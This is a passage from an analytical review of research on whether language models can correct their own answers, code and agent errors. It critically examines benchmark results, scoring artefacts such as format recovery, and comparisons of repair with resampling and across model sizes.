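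The reply is right that, for three of the four models, most of the damage came from prompts that pushed the model to change its answer. Neutral wording removed that damage, but the remaining gain is about one point or less. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, a difference of one question out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues report that the average gains are statistically significant given how many answers changed, but their term "universal" self-correction overstates an effect this small.

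Temperature can't explain all of the earlier losses either. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, with a prompt saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and both models still lost accuracy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a higher temperature made GPT-3.5's revisions worse but had little effect on GPT-4-Turbo's. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 tends to state its verdict before its reasons, so one randomly sampled token can commit it to rejecting a correct answer, while GPT-4-Turbo tends to give its reasons first, and these largely determine the verdict.

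In one of their smaller experiments, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it first answered without explaining its reasoning. A review in which it gave reasons before its verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score it got when the first prompt asked for reasoning and there was no review. So the review may have helped because it made the model reason, rather than because the model found errors.

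Liu and colleagues also tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with the neutral prompts. The average gain over three sets of questions was 0.6 points with 3 billion parameters, 4.3 with 7 billion and 11.7 with 14 billion. They cautiously interpreted this as a sign that larger models are better at unaided revision.

However, the first answers make this reading doubtful. On GSM8K the 14-billion-parameter model began at 74.5%, well below the 3-billion model's 85.2%, although larger models in a family normally do better on such problems. After revision it scored 88.6%, about as expected for its size. The most likely explanation is that many of its first answers were right but in a format the scoring program couldn't read, and that the second prompt fixed the format. Liu and colleagues don't test this.

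### Repeated revision

When a model revises its answer more than once, accuracy tends to level off. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, explain this with two probabilities. *CL* is the probability that a right answer stays right after a round of revision, and *CS* is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If a model changes only the answers it flags, *CS* is the hit rate times the repair rate, and 1 − *CL* is the false-alarm rate times the damage rate.

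Accuracy after round *t* comes from right answers that survived and wrong ones that the model repaired:

Acc(t) = Acc(t − 1) × CL + (1 − Acc(t − 1)) × CS

If both probabilities stay constant, there is one accuracy at which gains and losses balance. Subtracting this value from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by the same factor, α. The result is

Acc(t) = Upp − αᵗ × (Upp − Acc(0)), where Upp = CS ÷ (1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS

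Upp, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is the same number as the break-even accuracy, and a model can approach it from above or below. For the invented medium and large models, *CL* is 0.95 and *CS* is 0.3, so Upp is 86% and α is 0.65. Over three rounds, the medium model rises from 70% to 75.5%, 79.1% and 81.4%, while the large model falls from 95% to 91.8%, 89.6% and 88.3%. With enough rounds, both end up at 86%.

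The theory also explains the early gains. If an experimenter stops the process whenever the answer is right, *CL* equals 1 and Upp is 100%, however small *CS* is. Even very poor guessing would produce a perfect score given enough rounds.

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured the two probabilities in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next few. They did this for some combinations of eight models and eight question sets, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They also gave Llama-3-8B sets of answers that were anywhere from 0% to 100% correct, and its accuracy converged on the same value each time. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", that value was below the model's initial accuracy on GSM8K, so revision steadily lowered its accuracy.

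The formula works so well that it is a little surprising, because it treats all the questions in a test as alike. In Llama-3-8B both probabilities stayed nearly constant from round to round, although one would expect *CS* to fall as the easy repairs were made first. Perhaps they stayed constant because the model saw only its latest answer each time and the prompt just asked the question again. Other procedures may give less regular results, and Yang and colleagues exclude long reasoning from their claims.

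A positive *CS* isn't evidence of self-repair either, since a model that ignored its earlier answers and drew new ones would also correct some wrong answers. On average it would replace just as many right answers with wrong ones, so only a rise in accuracy shows that revising did better than drawing one new answer.

Yang and colleagues' formula predicts where accuracy will settle for a given model, task and prompt, but it doesn't restrict how high that can be. A model that repairs 30% of its wrong answers and ruins 1% of its right ones would settle at 97%. They go too far when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" on the grounds that the limits they measured weren't very high.

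Averages over a whole test also don't show which questions benefit. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation by another researcher named Yang (2026), reports an experiment with GPT-3.5 in which the effect differed between two sets of questions. The model wrote four answers to each question, criticised each one and then used the answers and criticisms to write a final answer. On HotpotQA, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. With the four answers but no criticisms, it scored 80.8%, so the criticisms seem to have caused the drop. On TruthfulQA, the criticisms brought the model's answers closer to the reference answers.

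Yang then sorted the HotpotQA questions by difficulty and by how many of the model's own answers were right. To get a wider spread, Yang used ten answers per question and added some that the model had given to slightly altered questions. Criticism helped when few of these answers were right, but began to hurt when about 20% were right for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. The same model can therefore gain on questions it mostly gets wrong and lose on those it mostly gets right, which is the pattern of the three invented models on a smaller scale.

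The measured loss on HotpotQA also depended on the scoring method. It was 4.1 points when people judged the answers and 13.5 points when a program counted only exact matches to the reference text. The second figure was larger because the program also rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

### Answers that the scoring program can't read

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) is devoted to this problem. Most tests of self-repair use a program that searches the model's text for a final answer and marks the question wrong if it doesn't find one. The text may be cut off at the length limit, or the model may copy a placeholder such as "<answer>" from its instructions. Format recovery occurs when the first answer is unreadable and the second is readable and right, so the score goes up even if the model never changed its answer.

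Each pair of answers falls into one of four groups:

| First answer | Second answer | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Content: repairs minus damage |
| Unreadable | Readable | Format recovery: a gain if the second answer is right |
| Readable | Unreadable | Format loss: a loss if the first answer was right |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | None |

The total change in score is the sum of these effects. Revision raised the score of Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, by 24 questions out of 300 (8 percentage points) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Format recovery added 32 questions and format loss removed 1. Among questions where the answers before and after revision were both readable, the model ruined 7 more than it repaired. An ordinary evaluation would report a clear success at self-correction, even though the gain came entirely from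 format recovery.

Chen and colleagues applied this split to Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and to Google's Gemma-4-12B. The tasks included mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short factual questions and code. Each model answered, then went through at most two rounds of review, with instructions to check its reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep its answer. The main results cover 29 "cells", each combining one model, one task and one wording of the review prompt.

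The largest gains came almost entirely from format recovery. Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points on MMLU, 13.8 of them from format recovery. Qwen3.5-4B gained 10.5 points on the same test, all from format recovery. In the 12 cells where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the effect of format exceeded the effect of content by a median of 5.5 points.

Whether revision appeared to help or hurt depended on the instructions. In an early version of the experiment, the review prompt encouraged long answers, and many second answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Qwen3.5-4B appeared to lose 6.8 points on GSM8K. With clearer instructions and a higher length limit, it appeared to gain 1.0. Nearly all of the loss and the gain came from format, so neither result is good evidence about the model's reasoning.

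This comparison is less clear for the smallest models than Chen and colleagues suggest. For Qwen3.5-0.8B on ARC, a set of school science questions, the content effect went from +4.4 points with the old prompts to −4.7 with the new ones, a larger change than in the format effect. The earlier figure may be unreliable because the old program for reading multiple-choice answers often extracted the wrong letter. Still, the change leaves open the possibility that new instructions also affect how a small model reasons.

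A more basic objection to the split is that nobody knows what an unreadable first answer would have been, so the model might really have changed its mind in the second round. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text the model had already written, added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and let the model produce only a valid letter or number, which made every answer readable. If the original gain came from format, it should now shrink towards the content effect.

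For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, forcing answers reduced the gain from 14.5 points to 5.3. The content effect was 0.8 points, so this closed 67% of the gap between the total gain and the content effect. The median across cells was 71%. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues attribute this median to 14 cells, but it matches the six cells in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, where values ranged from 55% to 85%. The other cells had too little format recovery for the measure to mean much, though in two of them the gap closed completely.

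So format explains most of the apparent gains, but perhaps not all. On MMLU, about 5 points remained for both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models may have made some real repairs on questions where the first answer was unreadable, since the content effect leaves those questions out. Or the added phrase may have changed a few answers because it is itself a new prompt. Chen and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

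Chen and colleagues also ran a simpler check, with mixed results. They took unreadable first answers and let the model continue from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, this recovered the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the full revision. But on two of the eight cells with reliable readings, the full revision recovered clearly more right answers. The check also used prompts from the early version of the experiment, so Chen and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

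Their split also gives a reason to distrust comparisons between prompts. An earlier method prompted GPT-3.5 to keep its answer if it was confident and to update it otherwise, with a reported rise in GSM8K accuracy from 74.9% to 78.5%. When Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts on Qwen3.5, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 89.5% to 88.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The method asks for the final answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses to mark headings, so the program sometimes read the wrong text as the answer. These results don't refute the original one, since OpenAI has retired that version of GPT-3.5 and nobody can repeat the experiment on it.

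### Revision in small and larger models

Setting format aside, the smaller and larger Qwen models behaved very differently. The table includes only questions with two readable answers, from the three tasks that all four model sizes were tested on. Each entry gives the share of answers that changed, then the content effect in points.

| Task | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
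| ARC | 17.2%, −4.7 | 7.5%, −5.3 | 0.3%, +0.3 | 0.8%, −0.7 |
| GSM8K | 4.5%, +1.0 | 15.5%, −2.3 | 0.3%, −0.3 | 0.8%, +0.3 |
| MMLU | 19.9%, −2.3 | 7.4%, −2.3 | 0.0%, 0.0 | 3.1%, +0.7 |

The two smaller models changed their answers often, and in five of six cases the changes did net harm. The two larger models hardly changed any answers, and Gemma-4-12B changed none of its readable answers on 200 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and the MATH set of competition problems.

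Between 2 and 4 billion parameters, the models stopped turning correct answers into wrong ones. The larger models still left their wrong answers unchanged, so self-repair did not appear at 4 billion. In the formula, a model that never changes an answer has a net change of zero, whether it can't detect its errors or detects them but can't find better answers.

There were a few exceptions among the larger models. On TriviaQA, which asks short factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B changed 11% of its answers and gained 3.0 points, and the 9-billion-parameter version changed 19% and gained 0.7. Both models also edited their programs freely on two sets of coding problems, which changed their scores by between −0.6 and +2.4 points. Chen and colleagues do not test any explanation for the gains on TriviaQA. Factual recall may vary more between attempts than worked solutions do, in which case revising an answer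 would be similar to sampling a new one.

The difference between the small and large models is big, but it comes from only four models. In a statistical analysis of individual answers, the odds of a change were about 16 times higher in the two smaller models, and the odds of a harmful change were about 21 times higher. Chen and colleagues warn against taking the tiny p-values from this analysis at face value. There are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so a test that treats each model as one observation can't give a p-value below one in three. They describe the result as a difference between the models they tested, not as a law of scale. This is the right reading because the four models may differ in more than their number of parameters.

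A possible remedy for small models is to revise an answer only when the model's confidence in it is low. Chen and colleagues calculated how well confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones for this rule to add at least one point. They measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-0.8B reached 0.52 but needed 0.78. None of the six cells with the two smallest models met its required level.

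The larger models' confidence was more informative, but they changed too few answers for it to help much. Even if they had always kept the better of the old and new answers, they would have gained at most 3.6 points over the better of two simple rules, always revising or never revising. Only Qwen3.5-9B on TriviaQA had both a useful confidence signal and some room for improvement, and the rule that Chen and colleagues had fixed in advance gained half a point there.

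To see whether this changes at a much larger scale, Chen and colleagues added Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, which has 550 billion parameters and uses about 55 billion for each token. Revision raised the score by 8.0 to 27.5 points across five combinations of model and task, and the content effect was zero in all five. They take this as provisional evidence that format matters more as models grow.

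The evidence for that is weak. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, probably because these models write long answers and reached the length limit. A higher limit might remove most of the effect, regardless of model size. The content effect also covers only questions where both answers were readable, about half of the questions for Hy3 on MMLU. Each combination had at most 200 questions, and the free service that provided Hy3 withdrew it before the researchers had finished.

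The main experiment also has limits. It is reported in a preprint, and Chen and colleagues decided to exclude cells with too many unreadable answers only after seeing early results. They ran the Qwen models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which may have affected some sizes more than others. Most importantly, they switched off the models' thinking mode, the kind of long reasoning before an answer that made a large difference to Qwen3 in Tsui's tests.

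### Models that already check their work

A model trained to reason at length may notice and repair errors before it gives its first answer. Asking it to review that answer then tests whether it can find errors it missed earlier. The remaining errors are fewer and probably harder to notice, so we should expect a smaller gain from the review even if the model is very good at self-repair.

Zhang's 2026 experiments included reasoning models. On Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning improved from 74.0% to 78.3% after an unaided review. This is larger than the average gain that the neutral prompts of 2024 gave any of the four main models, and it suggests that reviewing can still help after long reasoning. But the result covers only one model on one task, and Zhang cautions that the highest score in a comparison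 isn't necessarily a statistically established improvement.

Corr2Cause is also a favourable case, because its questions have only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it. Zhang's design measures the gain from an extra round of revision in a model that has already deliberated, which doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. That would require comparing the model with the same model before the training.

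## Repairing code and recovering in long tasks: results across model generations

Code can be checked by running it, so a model doesn't have to judge its own answer. If the tests are good, every wrong program fails and every right one passes, so the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. Revision then can't make the results worse, and the gain depends only on how many failures the model can repair.

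*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual self-repair loop, in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it on a set of tests. If a test fails, the model receives an error message or an input that produced the wrong output. It then writes a short explanation of what went wrong and a new version of the program, which the computer runs on the same tests.

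Self-repair can easily go wrong when the model explains its error. In one example, GPT-4 had to write a program that counts votes and names the candidate with more votes than anyone else. Its program named a winner only if someone had more than half the votes, so it failed a test in which the leader had 4 votes out of 11. GPT-4's explanation was that the program should also accept exactly half, but a program with that change would still fail the test.

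### Reflexion and the claim of emergence

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this loop that also works outside programming. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what it should have done differently, which the next prompt includes. An appendix describes the ability to specify self-corrections as "an emergent quality of stronger, larger models".

The evidence for this is limited. StarChat-beta, an open model, solved 26% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, both with and without reflection. GPT-4 solved 80% of the same exercises without reflection and 91% with it. The appendix also gives results for three OpenAI models on 100 HotPotQA questions, where the model either received the relevant text or had to search Wikipedia for it.

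| Model | With the relevant text | Searching Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 60% → 77% | 30% → 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% → 71% | 26% → 38% |
| GPT-4 | 68% → 80% | 39% → 51% |

All three models improved, but GPT-4, the strongest, didn't improve the most. It had fewer failures to repair, but that can't fully explain the result, because it also repaired a smaller share of them. With the relevant text, GPT-4 repaired 12 of its 32 failures (38%), while text-davinci-003 repaired 17 of 40 (43%).

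The two benchmarks also gave the models very different feedback. On HotPotQA, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the model tried again only if it was wrong. On HumanEval, the model had to write its own tests, up to six per problem. StarChat-beta may therefore have failed because it wrote bad tests, even if it could have repaired its programs with good ones. Bad tests also hurt GPT-4 on MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, where its score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with Reflexion. Of the programs that passed GPT-4's tests on MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

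But stopping at the correct answer doesn't explain all of the improvement on HotPotQA. Shinn and colleagues report that without reflection, retrying didn't solve any of the questions the model had failed the first time, which is surprising because its answers were partly random. In another comparison, where the model could already see its previous attempt, adding a written reflection raised its score by a further 8 points.

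They also removed parts of the loop to see what each contributed, using 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, to be solved in Rust, a programming language whose compiler gives detailed error messages.

| What GPT-4 used | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests to show when a program was correct, GPT-4 kept revising and broke some programs that already worked. When it had tests but no reflection step, it received the failures but didn't use them well enough to improve. Each difference is only four problems, but the results fit the idea that noticing an error and explaining it are separate obstacles.

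### Repairs compared with fresh attempts

Every repair uses computation that could have gone on writing a new program. Suppose that on a particular problem a fresh program passes with probability *p*, and a repair of a failed program passes with probability *r*. The chances of success with two programs are then:

one program and one repair: p + (1 − p) × r

two fresh programs: p + (1 − p) × p

Repairing a failed program is better than sampling a new one only if the repair is more likely to pass (*r* > *p*). If a fresh program passes 30% of the time and a repair passes 20% of the time, the overall chance of success is 44% with one repair and 51% with a second fresh program. Without a resampling baseline, a study would show only that repair raised the score from 30% to 44%, which doesn't justify using repair because resampling does better.

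This condition applies to each problem separately. Across a test set, most failures are on problems where *p* is low, so repair can be the better option even when *r* is well below the model's average pass rate.

Olausson and colleagues made this comparison with what they call a repair tree. The problem is the root, and the model's initial programs branch from it. Each failed program branches into one or more explanations, each with its repaired program. The researchers compared the chance that any program in the tree passes with the chance that any of the same number of fresh programs passes.

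On APPS, a set of programming problems that range from introductory to competition level, GPT-4 did better with more initial programs and fewer repairs of each. It did 1.05 times as well as the baseline when it wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, but 0.97 times as well when it wrote 2 programs and tried 10 repairs of each. This is probably because some initial programs are close to a solution and others are beyond repair, so having more starting points helps more than repeatedly repairing a bad one.

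The results did not follow model strength in any simple way:

- GPT-4 beat its baseline on APPS by up to 8%.
- GPT-3.5 made only marginal gains on APPS, and only when it wrote many initial programs. On HumanEval, where it already solved most problems, it gained up to 3%.
- Code Llama, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, gained up to 10% on HumanEval but mostly matched or fell below its baseline on APPS.

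These percentages are relative to the baseline, so an 8% gain would raise a pass rate of 50% to 54%. They also come from the best of many tree shapes, so a user who doesn't know the best shape in advance should expect a smaller gain. Counting the tokens in the explanations as well as the number of programs gave similar trends.

Code Llama had the largest relative gain from self-repair of the three models, which would be unexpected if the ability simply appeared at some size. GPT-3.5 gained more on harder problems, up to 34% at competition level, while Code Llama gained less as problems got harder. Olausson and colleagues think these gains are hard to predict because a model's chance of repairing a program tends to rise with its chance of writing a good one from scratch, which is the alternative to repair.

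### Who explains the error

Stronger models have a much clearer advantage in the success rates of individual repairs. Olausson and colleagues also had stronger models write explanations for weaker ones.

| Model that repairs | Model that explains | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| Code Llama | GPT-4 | 39.3% | – |
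| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 22.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | – | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.6% | 10.8% |

When GPT-4 explained the bugs, Code Llama's success rate on HumanEval more than quadrupled, and GPT-3.5 repaired about as many programs on APPS as GPT-4 did. This agrees with what Tyen and colleagues found when they told PaLM 2 where its errors were. The weaker models had struggled largely because they couldn't work out what was wrong.

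But better explanations don't account for all of GPT-4's advantage. On competition problems, GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's explanations succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4. An explanation can also describe how to solve the problem, so that the weaker model only has to turn the description into code. Since each model repaired its own failures, the rates come from different sets of programs. GPT-4's remaining failures are probably on harder problems, so the table may understate its advantage.

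GPT-4's explanations were also far from perfect. Olausson and colleagues recruited 15 graduate students and one professional engineer to explain 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two people working on each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for every explanation. Its repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. The relative gap was largest on competition problems, where human explanations raised the rate from 3.7% to 14.7%.

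Success depended heavily on the individual explanation, which the averages don't show. For most explanations, nearly all of the 25 repairs passed or nearly all failed. On one introductory problem, only 1 of the 50 repairs based on GPT-4's two explanations passed, compared with 42 of 50 based on the human ones. The experiment therefore provides much less evidence than its thousands of repairs suggest, though the overall difference is still large.

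Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The participants sometimes expressed doubt about their explanations, while GPT-4 never did. The participants had an advantage because they could read two of GPT-4's attempts before writing their own, so the study doesn't measure how well people do alone. It does show that GPT-4 could write many of the repairs once it had a better explanation of the error.

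Tests can also miss security flaws, since a program may do its job correctly and still let an attacker read a database. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, Gong, Gong and colleagues (2024) had four models complete 121 pieces of Python code in which a security flaw was likely, and 76% of the results were insecure. GPT-3.5 repaired 33.2% of the insecure programs and GPT-4 repaired 59.6%. Both did worse on programs they had written themselves, much as Tsui later found with planted errors.

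The models received the name and definition of the flaw, so they didn't have to discover what kind of problem to look for. Repeated repair with feedback from security scanners raised the success rates to between 65.9% and 85.5%. This process gave the models both more attempts and more information, so we can't tell how much the scanners alone contributed.

### Newer models from 8 billion parameters upwards

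All of these models are now old. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tests seven newer ones and reports that self-repair improves every model on both HumanEval and MBPP, including one with 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to five attempts at a problem. After a failure, it was given its latest program and the error message and asked for a corrected version.

The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt, the share solved after all five attempts, and the share of initial failures that the model repaired. The repair shares for MBPP are calculated from its scores.

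| Model | HumanEval | Failures repaired | MBPP | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% → 76.8% | 30% | 55.6% → 71.6% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% → 93.3% | 61% | 67.7% → 90.7% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% → 89.6% | 58% | 65.4% → 83.3% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% → 93.9% | 52% | 72.0% → 92.6% | 74% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% → 92.7% | 40% | 70.8% → 88.3% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% → 96.3% | 73% | 63.8% → 93.8% | 83% |
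| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% → 90.2% | 64% | 66.5% → 92.2% | 77% |

Arimbur reasonably concludes that even small newer models can repair code without special training. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama repaired only about half as large a share of its failures as the 70-billion-parameter one, so it isn't reasonable to conclude, as Arimbur also does, that newer models have closed the gap that earlier studies found. The smaller model also failed on more problems, presumably including many easier ones, which should have made its failures easier to repair.

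Every model improved, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the score could not fall. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt so far has passed, as in the early tests of reasoning. This scoring is more defensible for code, since programmers often have tests and can stop once their code passes. However, the same tests provided both the feedback and the final score, so a repair could pass by fitting those tests without being correct in general.

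Arimbur's results also don't contradict those of Olausson and colleagues as directly as Arimbur's paper suggests. Olausson and colleagues compared repair with writing new programs, while Arimbur's main result compares it with stopping after one attempt. By that weaker standard, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 would have improved too, because some of their repairs passed.

Repair seems to have improved somewhat between generations. In the first round of repair on HumanEval, the 8-billion-parameter Llama fixed 10 of its 54 failures, or 19%. Individual repairs succeeded 9.1% of the time for the older, larger Code Llama and 22.4% for GPT-3.5. The prompts and failed programs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small recent model can repair code about as well as GPT-3.5 did.

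Both sets of problems are easy by current standards and widely available, so the models may have seen solutions during training. Arimbur also tried 50 harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench, with these results:

| Model | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 16% |

The small Llama improved by only one problem. Flash repaired eight, but its first-attempt score of zero is suspicious because it did so well elsewhere. Arimbur attributes the zero partly to the problems' format, which requires programs to read input and print output, so some of the repairs may have fixed the format rather than the algorithm.

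Format recovery probably inflated Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains as well. Pro solved fewer HumanEval problems than the lighter Flash on the first attempt, and Arimbur reports that Pro's reasoning sometimes got mixed up with its code. The same thing happened to Qwen3 when Arimbur turned on its thinking mode. Qwen3's first-attempt score dropped from 87.8% to 75.0%, and although its gain from repair rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, it still finished lower, at 89.0% instead of 92.7%. Much of that 14.0-point gain came from repairing syntax errors that its own reasoning text had caused, so the increase is not good evidence that thinking made Qwen3 almost three times better at self-repair.

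### Which errors the models repaired

Repair rates varied considerably by type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program refers to something it hasn't defined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong result. On MBPP, they repaired about 63% of assertion errors, perhaps because the programs are shorter.

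The likely explanation is that some error messages reveal more about the bug than others. A name error identifies the missing variable or function, while an assertion error shows only that the answer is wrong, so the model must find the mistake in the logic. Assertion errors were the most common type for every model, so much of the remaining repair work required diagnosis beyond what the error message gave.

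In one of Arimbur's examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama failed with assertion errors three times before its next repair passed. In another, it failed with an assertion error on all five attempts. Llama 4 Maverick went from an assertion error to a name error, back to assertion errors, and finally to a program that never finished running. Most successful repairs came early, and the first two rounds produced 76 to 95% of the total gain.

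Asking for a step-by-step diagnosis also seemed to help, especially in the larger models. Over two rounds, it increased the gain from 9.8 to 11.6 points for the small Llama and from 6.7 to 12.2 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's first attempts scored from 81.1% to 84.1% in different sessions, even though the initial prompt was the same and the temperature was zero. Some of the difference between prompts may also be random variation.

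### Whether newer models should try again from scratch

Arimbur tested four of the seven models on HumanEval, comparing repair (writing one program and repairing it up to four times) with resampling (writing five programs from scratch).

| Model | Repair | Five fresh programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

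The small Llama did better when it discarded its failed programs and started again than when it tried to repair them. Repair was better for two of the other models, and the two methods did equally well for Qwen3. We would expect this if larger models use error messages more effectively, and it is the best evidence in the paper that scale still matters.

This isn't strong evidence, though. The differences are four to six problems out of 164, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama's first-attempt score varied by five problems between sessions. The temperature was zero for repair and 0.8 for fresh programs, so the comparison changes the randomness of the output as well as the feedback. Arimbur acknowledges this and suggests repeating the comparison with some randomness in both.

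Arimbur's claim that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling is harder to accept. For the small Llama, repair used 195,000 tokens and resampling used 219,000. But repair stopped once a program passed, while the resampling total appears to include all five attempts at every problem, even when the first was correct, although resampling could also use the tests to stop early.

Five attempts at each of 164 problems produce 820 programs, averaging about 270 tokens each. The small Llama's repair process needed 341 programs. If resampling with early stopping needed about the same number, it would use roughly 90,000 tokens, less than half as many as repair. Resampling would also use fewer tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama by the same rough calculation, because a repair prompt has to include the failed program and the error message. Repair may still solve more problems in larger models,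 but the reported savings seem to result from how the two methods were run.

### Getting unstuck

An agent is a system in which a model chooses an action, such as running a command, sees the result and then chooses the next action. In a long task, one mistake can affect everything the agent does afterwards, so to finish, it must either avoid mistakes or recover from them.

Shinn and colleagues give an example from AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both objects on one desk, picked up the mug and went to a different desk. It tried to use the lamp there twice, and nothing happened either time. The model then wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on the first desk, and it succeeded on the next attempt.

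With reflections like this, an agent built on GPT-3 eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. But the system reset the game before each new attempt, so the agent never had to undo the effects of a mistake. The researchers also wrote a rule to detect when the agent was stuck, for example when it had repeated an action too often. On WebShop, where the agent has to find products in an online shop, the method gave no clear improvement after four attempts, and the reflections were unhelpful.

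Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied recovery within a single attempt in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes and less often repeated actions that had already failed.

This comparison is between model generations, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size. It also includes only failed runs. Because it leaves out runs in which the newer model made a mistake, recovered and finished the task, it may understate that model's ability to recover. The newer model's failures also probably came from harder tasks, where the mistakes would have been different.

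Kwa and colleagues also found that agents still struggled without clear feedback or when they had to look for information. But their tasks were easier in other ways, since few penalized a single mistake and the environment usually changed only when the agent acted. It is much easier for an agent to edit a file again after a failed test than to recover from sending an email to the wrong person.

### Why longer horizons don't measure recovery

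METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Better recovery from mistakes could have contributed to the increase, but so could making fewer mistakes.

A formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, helps to show why the two are hard to separate. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that steps are independent and that it never corrects an error. It completes *t* steps without an error with probability *pᵗ*, so the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is

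H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A small improvement in accuracy at each step greatly increases the length of task a model can finish. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps.

If the model repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do harm, the chance of a harmful error at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*). A model with 99% accuracy that repairs half of its errors can complete about 138 steps. If it repairs 90% of them, it can complete about 693, the same horizon as a model with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none.

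*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that METR's time horizons include the agent's recovery during a run, and recommends recording repairs and damage separately. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), time-horizon curves can't identify how the risk of failure changes during a task, but repeated runs can. Measuring recovery separately requires looking at what happens after an error, which is difficult in ordinary software tasks because it's often unclear which action was the mistake.

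### When earlier errors cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues used a task so simple that every error was easy to identify. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it saw one of the words, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

The study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones. Even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

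Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption of independent steps. This might have happened because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

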